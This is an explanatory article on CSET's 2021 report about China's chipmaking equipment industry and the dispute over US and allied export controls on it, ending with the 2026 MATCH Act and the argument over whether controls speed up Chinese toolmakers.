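# CSET's report "China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment" and the dispute over export controls on chipmaking machines

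## The report's argument about chipmaking machines

*China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* is a policy report by Will Hunt, Saif M. Khan and Dahlia Peterson from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Catalogues disagree on its year, but Hunt dates it to March 2021 in CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a 2022 brief he wrote with Andre Barbe. The report covers semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the machines that make computer chips. China imports most of its advanced SME and wants to build its own. Hunt, Khan and Peterson think this will be very hard but not impossible. They think success depends on China's access to five resources, which they call accelerants, and that the United States and its allies should restrict that access.

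Two of the three later joined the government they were advising. According to CSET, Hunt went on leave to become a special advisor for policy at the US Commerce Department, which administers most export controls. Khan held posts there and at the White House, according to CSET's page for *Rewiring the Chip Landscape*, a later event on the equipment market.

### From component to chip

A chip begins as a small patch on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. In a chip factory, or fab, the wafer goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS.

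A fab builds a chip in layers. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) describes how each layer is made. A deposition tool lays down a film, and another machine coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography tool shines light through a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the resist dissolves where the light has fallen. An etching tool then carves the pattern into the film underneath. After the wafer is cleaned, a machine flattens its surface (chemical mechanical planarization) so that the next layer can go on top. Metrology and inspection tools measure the wafer and look for defects throughout the process.

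Lithography largely determines how small a chip's features can be. Immersion DUV machines shine deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, through a layer of water. EUV machines, the next generation, use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres. A fab without EUV can print finer features than one immersion exposure allows by exposing the same layer several times, a technique known as multi-patterning, though this adds steps. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC introduced its 7-nanometre chips with immersion machines. "7 nanometre" names a technology generation, or node, and each new node packs in roughly twice as many transistors as the last. In 2021 Khan and colleagues regarded EUV as necessary for mass production at 5 nanometres. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, report that Chinese firms are starting to succeed in making near-frontier chips on the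 older DUV machines.

Toolmakers themselves depend on suppliers. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts. ASML, the Dutch firm that is the only seller of these machines, gets the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German firms, and the light source from Cymer, its American subsidiary. A few countries therefore hold most of the early stages of the chain that runs from components to machines to fabs to chips. In 2019 American firms (chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) had 44 percent of the market for fab tools, Japanese firms 29 percent, European firms 23 percent and Chinese firms 1 percent. Policy writers call a stage of the chain a chokepoint when so few suppliers hold it that their governments can deny it to others.

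### The diagnosis

CSET begins its summary of the report by saying that China relies entirely on the United States and its allies for advanced commercial chips, which lets those governments withhold chips from Chinese actors who threaten human rights or international security. Hunt gave military AI, hypersonic missiles and surveillance as examples in The Wire China's *The Chip Choke Point* (2021). "Having leverage over these cases is really important," he said.

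The dependence is also expensive for China, which imports most of the chips it consumes. According to CSET, China is responding by building fabs with American, Japanese and Dutch machines for now, and it hopes to replace those machines with its own in the longer term. If it does, those countries will lose their leverage over China's chipmaking.

Chinese toolmakers had serious weaknesses in almost every type of tool, and the worst were in lithography, metrology and inspection. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography firm, had reportedly developed a machine for 90-nanometre chips, which were long out of date, and Khan and colleagues found that even Chinese fabs were not using it for mass production. SMEE's machines were mostly used for packaging, the easier work of enclosing finished chips. The firm planned to have an immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips by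 2021 or 2022. Chinese toolmakers were stronger in etching, where only the most advanced type, atomic layer etching, was still a chokepoint. In deposition they had small market shares but some capable products.

They faced incumbents with many patents and experienced engineering teams. Before the report came out, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) gave a forecast from Khan's work on it with Hunt and Peterson. China would probably need at least a decade to develop the most advanced tools of the day, such as EUV, to a standard fit for mass production. Khan added that the timeline would depend on what the United States, its allies and China did.

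The report went beyond CSET's earlier papers in examining that condition. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) covered the export controls already in force. The supply-chain study of January 2021 mapped who led in each part of the supply chain, and its companion brief identified which chips, design software, materials and machines to deny China. That brief already contained several of the report's recommendations. Hunt, Khan and Peterson added an account of how a toolmaking industry that is far behind might catch up, and therefore what a government would have to obstruct to prevent it.

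### Five accelerants

Components come first in CSET's list. A Chinese firm that can import finished light sources or optics for its machines doesn't have to spend years developing them. To build an EUV machine without these imports, it would need substitutes for the specialist suppliers Zeiss, Trumpf and Cymer. The Chinese government had recognised the problem. According to EqualOcean's June 2021 analysis, *Deep Dive*, a state programme called the 02 Special Project gathered Chinese makers of lithography parts around SMEE and required them to supply their most advanced products exclusively to it. Imports would matter most until this domestic supply chain worked.

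Subsidies are the second accelerant. CSET expected China to give its toolmakers billions of dollars over five years, probably more than the young industry could absorb efficiently. Khan put state support for the whole Chinese chip industry at $15 billion a year; of an initial $12.7 billion, 65 percent was for fabs, 17 percent for chip designers and only 8 percent for equipment and materials together. Even this smaller share could be too much, likely because more funding does not readily supply what toolmakers most lack, such as engineers who have already brought a scanner to market and fabs willing to try out prototypes. If so, cutting the subsidies somewhat would change little, while a better supply of parts, people or customers would let toolmakers use money they could not otherwise spend well.

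Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down. Chinese firms can get it by inspecting and reverse-engineering foreign tools, or by stealing it. Khan cites a case in which former ASML employees passed intellectual property to XTAL, a Chinese lithography firm.

Drawings are of limited use to a firm, however, because much of the skill in building these machines is tacit know-how that engineers learn on the job. CSET counted about 1,100 Chinese nationals working at toolmakers outside China. Few return, but those who do bring valuable experience and often get top jobs. Because the pool is so small, even a modest rise in the rate of return could help a Chinese firm considerably. Policy toward these workers is also delicate, because a rule that forced them out of their jobs would deprive foreign firms of useful employees, some of whom would return to China.

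The last accelerant is collaboration between toolmakers and fabs. A fab judges a machine by its throughput (the number of wafers it processes per hour) and its effect on yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Getting both high enough takes years of testing and feedback from buyers. ASML sold its first EUV tool in 2010, but the technology became viable for mass production only in 2020, even though Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the three leading chipmakers, had all invested in ASML to support the research. Chinese toolmakers have had trouble finding such partners. Trials take up production time and spoil wafers, so a fab that can buy a proven foreign machine has little reason to run them. The toolmaker then gets neither the feedback nor the revenue that would pay for its next model.

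### Seven recommendations

CSET presents the recommendations as ways to reduce China's access to one or more of these accelerants, though some are only loosely related to any accelerant.

To counter the first accelerant, the report proposes controls on components such as light sources, laser amplifiers and optics for EUV machines, and light sources for immersion machines. CSET grants that China is already trying to make these parts itself, and the controls aim to stop Chinese firms from using imports to bypass that long and expensive effort. Controlling EUV components required little legal change. Khan noted that the American control list and that of the Wassenaar Arrangement (an export-control agreement among 42 countries) already covered "specially designed components" of EUV tools, and he wanted governments to read the phrase as including light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. In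 early 2021, however, no such controls applied even to complete immersion machines.

The report also recommends controlling the advanced machines themselves, "especially any SME that China has yet to acquire." This would limit the accelerant of explicit knowledge, because engineers can't reverse-engineer a machine they don't have. The report stresses machines not yet in China because Chinese engineers can already study the others. CSET expects the controls would also slow the progress of Chinese fabs and weaken the country's chip industry as a whole. The recommendation was a large change from existing practice. Barbe and Hunt's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, also from CSET, reports that American exporters filed only seven licence applications to sell chipmaking equipment to China in 2018, and the government approved all of them. The Dutch government had gone further in 2019, when it decided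 not to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. The American, Japanese and Dutch rules that followed from 2022 adopted much of the recommendation.

CSET wants tighter controls on exporting technical documents and data to China, but looser controls on sharing technical knowledge with Chinese nationals who work in the United States. American law treats the release of controlled technical knowledge to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so an employer may need a licence before showing certain files to a Chinese engineer. CSET recommends more exemptions and faster licensing. According to Khan, licences for Chinese nationals took nearly seven weeks on average in 2019, and some took eight months. He estimated that no more than about 6,000 Chinese nationals held skilled technical jobs in the American chip industry and related fields,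 and warned that strict licensing would force firms to lay such workers off and hasten their return to China. The recommendation is the least intuitive part of the programme, but on the report's own premises it is one of the soundest, because it would make it easier for these workers to stay in the United States and so limit the flow of tacit know-how, the fourth accelerant, to China.

Investment screening covers both the knowledge in a toolmaker's files and the knowledge its engineers hold, because a buyer of the company gets both. The United States already screened such purchases. CSET wants allies to align their screening with US practice, presumably because a buyer turned away in one country can look for a similar firm in another.

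The remaining recommendations are less direct. CSET recommends that the US government study which components are chokepoints, how much value they add to a machine and how technology reaches China. This would mainly help with later controls on components. The report also recommends studying Chinese subsidies and making them more transparent, and possibly challenging them at the World Trade Organization if they turn out to be illegal. It suggests that the allies could relax export controls if China cut its subsidies. Subsidy cuts would probably do little to slow Chinese toolmakers if they already have more money than they can use well, although the offer might be useful in bargaining.

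Finally, the report recommends that the United States and its allies spend on research and worker training. This is meant to keep the leading firms advancing, so that Chinese firms have further to go, rather than to deny China anything. CSET reasons that Western and Japanese toolmakers have an incumbency advantage because they sell to the world's leading fabs, which give them revenue and product feedback. Under the fifth accelerant, Chinese toolmakers lack both. But none of the seven recommendations would directly stop a Chinese toolmaker from working with a Chinese fab, and it is difficult to think of one that could, because both firms are in China and a foreign government has no licence to refuse.

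### Foreign machines and the fifth accelerant

A foreign government can change a fab's reasons for cooperating with Chinese toolmakers, which creates a problem for the argument. Chinese fabs have neglected Chinese tools at least partly because they could buy better ones. If the United States and its allies withhold those, Chinese machines no longer compete with a proven alternative, and fabs have reason to accept the wafers spoiled in trials, lend their engineers and place orders. Controls on machines would then reduce one accelerant, the supply of explicit knowledge, but increase another, collaboration with fabs.

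In its summary of the report, CSET counts the harm to Chinese fabs as a gain and does not weigh this incentive against it. Khan's companion brief partly answers this. He expected controls to freeze or even shrink China's advanced production. Fewer engineers would then build up relevant skills, and China "could lose local customers for domestically produced SME." A Chinese company developing an etching machine, for example, would have fewer production lines on which to refine it. This only works if the controls block a machine that the production line needs. Lithography tools fit best, since Khan argued that a fab without them for a given node will not buy the other machines for that node either.

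The answer is weaker for a fab that already has its lithography machines. Khan's evidence suggested that Chinese fabs were stockpiling imported equipment. He thought they might eventually be unable to maintain it if controls on technical data also stopped foreign firms from servicing it, but he called this the more speculative part of the forecast and acknowledged that it could take years. Meanwhile, a fab that has working scanners but cannot get new foreign etching or deposition tools is about the best partner a Chinese toolmaker could have.

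Khan did see the danger in one case. Some suppliers sell machines that combine atomic layer etching, which China lacked, with reactive ion etching, in which the Chinese firm AMEC was already advanced. Export controls on the combined machine could shift sales to AMEC. Khan proposed that suppliers sell the two functions as separate tools, and he argued more generally that governments should control an item only when China cannot produce it. This rule limits the damage by keeping foreign competition in markets where Chinese firms have products to sell, but those firms still have an incentive to develop what they cannot yet make.

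The strength of that incentive depends on where governments set the threshold for controls. Khan projected that fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones, would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021, with about $1.1 billion for production at 16 nanometres and below, $7.5 billion at 28 and below, and $9.6 billion at 45 and below. These sums are rough upper limits on the sales that foreign toolmakers would lose under a complete ban at each threshold. Foreign-owned fabs might be exempt, and some demand would disappear because fabs that cannot get lithography machines do not expand. Still, a ban at 16 nanometres would leave most of the Chinese market open to foreign competition, while one at 45 would close most of it and leave Chinese toolmakers with whatever demand remained.

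Khan considered whether to control lithography alone or every chokepoint among the machines. If only lithography were controlled, China could concentrate its subsidies on that problem and keep importing the other tools. Controlling every chokepoint would force it to solve all the problems at once, a prospect he called "daunting" and thought might persuade China to keep importing chips instead. But broad controls also give Chinese toolmakers captive customers, because Chinese fabs can't buy the controlled tools abroad. Which effect is larger depends on how many kinds of tool Chinese firms were already close to mastering, and on how long Chinese fabs could keep running while the toolmakers caught up. CSET wrote in July 2025 that restrictions on advanced foreign tools give Chinese fabs a further incentive to co-develop and buy domestic ones.

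## The case for controlling equipment together with allies

Supporters of stricter controls worry less about that incentive than about foreign substitutes. A Chinese fab that can't buy an American machine can often buy a Dutch or Japanese one. Lam Research competes with Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, in etching, deposition and cleaning. If Washington alone stops Lam from selling an etching machine to a Chinese fab, the fab may buy Tokyo Electron's and make the same chips. Lam would then lose a sale with little effect on China. The United States has no complete lithography machine to withhold, because the leading makers are ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon.

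In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) gave a House subcommittee one of the fullest versions of the argument. McGuire had worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Tools account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and McGuire thinks China will find them harder to copy than almost any other technology. A fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. Controls on AI chips also depend on controls on machines, because refusing to sell China a chip achieves little once China can make an equivalent.

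The 90-nanometre figure applies to a production line that uses only Chinese machines. Chinese fabs can combine domestic machines with imported ones, so what they can make depends on what every supplier country will sell them.

### Kinds of control

An export rule can target a machine, a buyer or a use. A rule that targets a machine requires a licence to ship it to anyone in a given country. A buyer can't avoid the rule by setting up a new company, but it also stops sales to fabs that make chips for washing machines.

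A control by buyer applies to named companies. The main American one is the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of firms that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled American goods. The list doesn't restrict other buyers, but a listed firm can work through affiliates that are not on it. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that between 2023 and 2024 Lam may have shifted some sales from restricted companies to newer substitutes, which Washington restricted only later. Equipment can therefore get around American controls even when no allied country supplies it.

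An end-use control forbids supplying machines for a specified purpose, such as making the most advanced chips. It works only if the seller knows what the fab will do with the machines. A fab could buy an immersion lithography machine for 28-nanometre production and later use it with multi-patterning to print 7-nanometre chips, and a foreign government might have trouble detecting the change.

American law can also apply to machines that never pass through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over goods that foreign firms make with American software or technology. The Select Committee argues that Washington could apply the rule to any foreign chipmaking tool, because the tools contain chips made with American technology. Washington doesn't need an ally's consent to use the rule, though it may need the ally's help to enforce it.

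The Wassenaar Arrangement, the obvious forum for agreeing on joint controls, adds items to its common list only by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block a new entry aimed at China. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have therefore had to negotiate among themselves and then write separate national rules, which can leave gaps in the controls.

### Controls since 2018

McGuire dates the policy to 2018, when the first Trump administration put the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. The company nearly went out of business. In 2019 the administration persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV exports to China, and in 2020 it listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Still, the Select Committee found that the Commerce Department kept granting licences to supply SMIC even after the listing.

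In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States imposed controls on exporting a set of tools needed for advanced production to anywhere in China. It also cut off advanced Chinese fabs from all American tools, even less advanced ones, and stopped Americans from servicing machines at those fabs. For logic chips, "advanced" meant 14 or 16 nanometres and below.

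Dutch and Japanese firms could have filled many of the orders that American firms had to refuse. Washington reached an understanding with both governments in January 2023, and both introduced controls later that year. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i. The American rules of December 2024 added many Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List and widened the foreign direct product rule, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, finds no substantive American update after that.

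McGuire compared the American and allied rules as they stood in November 2025:

| Type of control | United States | Japan and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Listed tools, anywhere in China | Blocks them, with specially designed components | Largely match the American list; both sides still allow some immersion machines |
| Other tools for advanced Chinese fabs | Blocks all of them | Block only certain advanced tools |
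| Servicing at advanced Chinese fabs | Bars Americans from doing it | Largely allow it |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Blocks them for most firms | Allow them, unless specially designed for a listed tool |

SMIC South, China's most advanced fab, shows why McGuire cares about the lower rows. It has the country's largest 7-nanometre production line and can't legally obtain any American technology, yet allied tools and maintenance have helped it keep running, expand and improve its yields. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate machines and change parts. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.

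ChinaTalk is less sure, because most of the field engineers are Chinese and work for local offices or subcontractors. They could keep doing the same job for the fabs if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew. Replacement parts would be harder to find. An immersion scanner regularly needs a new excimer laser, usually from Cymer or the Japanese firm Gigaphoton, and it's unclear how well a Chinese supplier such as RSLaser could replace those firms. If Chinese suppliers couldn't fill the gap, a ban on servicing would probably do much more damage if it also covered parts.

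The Select Committee obtained data on continued sales to China from Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together have an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world market. China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, and accounted for 39 percent of their revenue. ASML sold most of that year's immersion machines to China. State-owned enterprises made up 69 percent of the five firms' Chinese revenue.

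These totals don't measure how far allies undercut American policy, because three of the five firms are American and many of the machines fell outside the rules. The committee did not look for or allege any illegal sales. A more relevant finding is that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its controls on American firms. The increase may not have lasted, since partial figures for early 2025 showed a slight fall in the two firms' sales to such companies.

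The committee wants allies to match American controls, through incentives if possible and the foreign direct product rule if not. It also wants much broader controls, which would ban the export to anywhere in China of any tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the large size that modern fabs use, and would cover logic chips up to 40 nanometres. By Khan's 2021 projections, a threshold near there would close off most of China's equipment market. The committee also proposes that any fab in the world using American or allied tools be barred from using Chinese ones, which would keep Chinese toolmakers from selling to fabs outside China.

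### The 2021 recommendations and the law

The October 2022 rules and the allied controls that followed carried out much of what Hunt, Khan and Peterson had recommended for complete machines. By late 2024 all three governments controlled the newer immersion scanners, but a Chinese fab could still get some of the older ones. That exception matters because Fedasiuk and Torres found that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips on DUV machines.

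Governments have done less to control components. Under the allied rules, a Chinese company building its own etching machine can still order a general-purpose pump or power supply from Japan or Europe. This gap complicates the report's argument because the current rules help Chinese toolmakers, contrary to Washington's aims. Their customers have lost access to some foreign machines, while the toolmakers can still buy many foreign parts.

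The law partly matches the report's proposals on deemed exports. The licence requirements that the United States introduced for chipmaking tools in 2022 exempt deemed exports, so they did not add paperwork for Chinese engineers already working there. This avoids the layoffs that Khan feared, but CSET also wanted faster licensing under older controls, which the exemption does not provide. The ban on Americans supporting advanced Chinese fabs goes further than the report's proposals on know-how. It applies to citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, so it also limits the help that Chinese fabs can get from engineers who trained in the United States.

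Khan later held posts at the White House and the Commerce Department, but that doesn't prove the report caused any of this. McGuire instead traces the policy to Biden administration officials who saw how much the earlier measures against Fujian Jinhua and SMIC had achieved and decided to expand them.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to close the gaps between American and allied rules. Senator Ricketts, its lead sponsor in the Senate, argues that it is needed because Chinese firms evade the Entity List through front companies and subsidiaries, and because allies provide tools and servicing that American firms are not allowed to (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

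The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allies a deadline to adopt controls equivalent to American ones. Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State Departments would list the equipment and Chinese facilities that the act covers. They would open talks with allies immediately. Within 150 days they would have to certify, for each country that supplies such equipment, either that it had adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's tools, directly or by restricting the use of essential components in them. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking verifiable steps to comply. They could later lift the controls if the ally adopted its own.

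As introduced, both versions of the bill would ban sales of all immersion DUV machines to China, including those for older chips, except to existing foreign-owned fabs. They would also require licences for servicing at advanced Chinese fabs and at facilities belonging to five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Officials would normally refuse these licences. Servicing includes repairs, remote software updates and training. Both versions also treat every Chinese toolmaker as a covered facility, which would cut these companies off from American and allied components. On this point the bill comes closer to the 2021 report than any rule now in force does.

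Besides the machines it names, the Senate bill would control other tools unless China and the other countries of concern could meet 75 percent of their own demand with versions good enough that foreign makers of advanced chips would willingly use them. This resembles Khan's rule that governments should control only what China cannot produce. However, the bill applies this test as of the date of enactment. Read literally, it would keep foreign suppliers out of a market even after Chinese firms had mastered the tool.

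The House and Senate bills, as introduced, differ in ways that could matter, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would expire after five years, while the Senate bill has no end date. The House bill also presumes that a wider range of equipment is covered. It names ten Chinese toolmakers, including AMEC and SMEE, as warranting comprehensive controls, although this adds little because both bills cover all ten anyway. The Senate bill requires more before Washington can act against an ally. Officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially harm national security. The Senate bill also calls for "positive incentives" to win allies over, but provides no money for them.

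The bill has since become milder. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed the blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve deep features at very low temperatures. The narrowed version still requires licences for servicing, but *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* says that applications would no longer face a policy of denial.

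*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that congressional leaders moved in July to add the MATCH Act and two measures on AI chips to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing denounced this. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the addition on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a good chance of becoming law. As of 5 December it had not yet passed, and Congress was aiming for a final vote before the year-end recess.

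### Allied objections

The Dutch government objects above all to Washington deciding Dutch export policy. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Prime Minister Rob Jetten said in late November that he would raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said that allies should settle export controls by consultation, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

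ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the proposed controls would reduce the company's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says lost sales would also push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster.

The sponsors reply that they are giving allies a last chance to act on their own. Ricketts argues that China must be denied advanced equipment to stop it from building its own chip industry. The sponsors can also point out that American officials have pressed for closer alignment since 2022, and that the Dutch and Japanese governments have acted several times, but Chinese buyers could still get servicing and most components three years later. American toolmakers also object that their competitors earn money from work they have to refuse. That is a reason to treat the companies alike, though Washington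 could also do so by loosening its own rules.

The record supports the sponsors' claim that persuasion has been slow, but there is less evidence on whether compulsion would work. ChinaTalk points to 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. The parallel isn't exact, because Europe saw the pipeline as a matter of energy security, and the Netherlands and Japan already accept some use of the foreign direct product rule against smuggling. But compulsion would mean threatening ASML, which the United States can hardly do without. Cutting it off from American parts would soon hurt Intel and TSMC, which need its EUV machines for their most advanced chips.

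The softer servicing rule makes the outcome even harder to predict. If Congress requires a licence but no longer tells officials to refuse it, the Commerce Department will decide how much help ASML can give Chinese fabs. ChinaTalk describes the second Trump administration as reluctant to update the controls and at times willing to consider relaxing them. A senior European official quoted by 葉 says the White House has told the EU only that the bill is Congress's initiative.

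## The case that controls speed up China's toolmakers

ASML's warning about Chinese rivals summarizes an argument that some analysts have made at length. In *Innovation under Pressure*, Triolo (2026) argues that without American controls, Chinese fabs would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic machines because they had to compete with the best in the world. He rejects the common view that China was always determined to build its own chipmaking tools. The rules of October 2022 left the advanced fabs little choice but to turn to Chinese toolmakers, who gained experience on working production lines much sooner than they otherwise would have.

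Triolo's main example is memory chips. YMTC, which makes flash memory, has had no American tools or servicing since 2022. It used to make American and Japanese suppliers compete for its business, but now relies on AMEC and Naura, two leading Chinese toolmakers. One of its advanced lines uses only Chinese tools, and its third fab will reportedly do the same. CXMT, another memory chipmaker, lost access to American tools in January 2025, and Chinese toolmakers can now develop their products there too. Triolo thinks AMEC and Naura have moved from copying foreign designs to improving their own, and that their experience in memory will later help them with logic chips, which are harder to make.

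He expects that by 2028 any new fab in China will be able to get half its tools from Chinese firms, even without state support. He concludes that relaxing the controls is the only way Washington can still slow Chinese toolmaking. Much of his evidence comes from unnamed people in the industry, one of whom called the switch to domestic tools the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich worry more about the harm to American toolmakers in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They argue that Chinese buyers who no longer trust American suppliers "design out" their tools and replace them with Chinese, Japanese or European ones. American toolmakers then lose revenue that would have paid for research, and with it some of their technical lead.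 Two of these toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the study and have an interest in the outcome. The study criticises unilateral controls and favours incentives for allies to join a common regime, so it partly agrees with supporters of the MATCH Act.

@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who reports 30 years in lithography, makes a related argument about scanners in *Lithography War*. The engineer points out that Nikon builds immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced fabs. A Chinese newcomer has even less chance while Chinese fabs can buy some ASML machines. But if a ban on servicing forced ASML to abandon the roughly 350 immersion scanners it has in China, a Chinese toolmaker could take them apart and study the data they generate. The data would be less useful if the scanners soon stopped working, as McGuire's view of China's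 dependence on ASML implies they would.

### China's plans before the controls

Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the same think tank, replies to the critics in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. He shows that China planned to replace foreign tools well before Washington restricted them. A September 2015 government roadmap set targets for the localization rate, the share of equipment bought by fabs in China that Chinese toolmakers supply. The target was 50 percent before 2020 for tools used at 90 to 32 nanometres. The roadmap also called for Chinese immersion machines before 2025 and Chinese EUV machines before 2030. The state also began funding toolmakers early, with an investment in AMEC from its main chip fund in 2015 and $1.3 billion in support for Naura in 2021.

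This evidence shows the government's goals, but Triolo's claim is mostly about what fabs bought. By Allen's own figures, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, though he also cites a Bernstein Research estimate of 15 percent. These figures cover all tools, so they don't correspond exactly to the roadmap's targets. Still, they suggest that eight years of official ambition had done little to change what fabs bought. That fits both Triolo's account and the 2021 report's view that Chinese toolmakers lacked willing customers.

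Allen also argues that China made its greatest progress in sectors without export controls, such as solar cells and electric cars. Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally, and its suppliers now also sell to its Chinese competitors. Foreign companies can evidently build up Chinese rivals by doing business with them, a possibility that Triolo gives little weight. But the comparison is between whole industries, and chipmaking tools are far more complex than solar cells. Allen doesn't claim that controls would have stopped China in either sector.

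Until October 2022, foreign companies could train the staff of advanced Chinese fabs, repair their machines and sometimes do contract research for them. Chinese toolmakers could generally buy critical American components and hire American experts. The controls ended much of this, so they hindered Chinese toolmakers as well as giving them customers.

Allen looked for the controls' net effect in the research spending of eight listed Chinese toolmakers. That spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, but growth has slowed somewhat since 2021. One possible reason is that American measures between 2018 and 2020 had already made Beijing and the fabs about as eager as they could be, so the later rules mainly took away foreign help. Another is that fabs were stockpiling foreign machines and temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. Allen grants that the data can't settle the question.

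The stockpiling also delayed the loss of revenue that Reinsch and colleagues feared. In every year from 2016 to 2024, the three largest American toolmakers increased their revenue faster in China than elsewhere. But buyers can't stockpile forever. Five major Japanese toolmakers' combined sales in China fell by 12 percent in the year to March 2026. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) attributes the fall to China's push for domestic equipment.

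A clearer harm to the United States is that its toolmakers have moved production abroad. Allen found that the three firms' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times exports of such equipment from the United States in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that firms originally moved production to legally avoid rules that applied only to goods shipped from the United States.

Allen's best point is about what would happen if Washington relented. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain, although the company faced no significant American controls. They did this because they feared future controls, and it is hard to see what promise from Washington could now remove that fear. This weakens Triolo's recommendation more than his explanation, because the fear came from earlier American actions against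 other Chinese companies, beginning with the telecoms firm ZTE in 2018.

### Market shares by tool type

If controls have helped Chinese toolmakers, their sales should have grown, and grown most where fabs lost foreign suppliers. CSET compared world market shares in 2019 and 2024, using data from the research firm TechInsights:

| Tool type | China's share of the world market | Leading country in 2024 |
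|---|---|---|
| Planarization | Up 8 points | United States, 60% |
| Etching and cleaning | Up 6 points, to almost 9% | United States, 59% of dry etching |
| Deposition | From 2% to 7% | United States, 61% |
| Lithography | Almost unchanged | Netherlands, 79% |

Some of the growth came suddenly after the October 2022 rules. China's share in planarization rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, nearly all of it from one company, Hwatsing. Hwatsing says SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT all use its machines, which helps its research. Piotech gained nearly all its share of the market for chemical vapour deposition tools in the last two years of the period. This timing supports Triolo's argument. Other gains came partly from older policies. China shares first place with Japan in dry stripping tools, which remove used photoresist, largely because a Chinese investor, Beijing E-Town,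 bought the American firm Mattson in 2016.

Differences in China's progress between tools seem to depend more on how hard the tools are to make. CSET describes planarization tools as less complex than other fab tools. In atomic layer deposition, the most advanced way of laying down films, China gained no market share and had less than 1 percent in 2024, and it made almost no progress in lithography. The backfire argument can still explain the lithography result, because Chinese fabs could keep buying many of ASML's immersion scanners and had little reason to try a Chinese one. Triolo says SMIC bought enough of ASML's scanners that it doesn't currently need domestic machines for the critical layers of its 7-nanometre chips.

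CSET's data have limits. TechInsights collects revenue figures from the companies themselves and supplements them with public information and modelling. The figures exclude tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, which could matter for Huawei. They also don't include buyers' locations, so they can't show how far fabs in China have replaced foreign machines.

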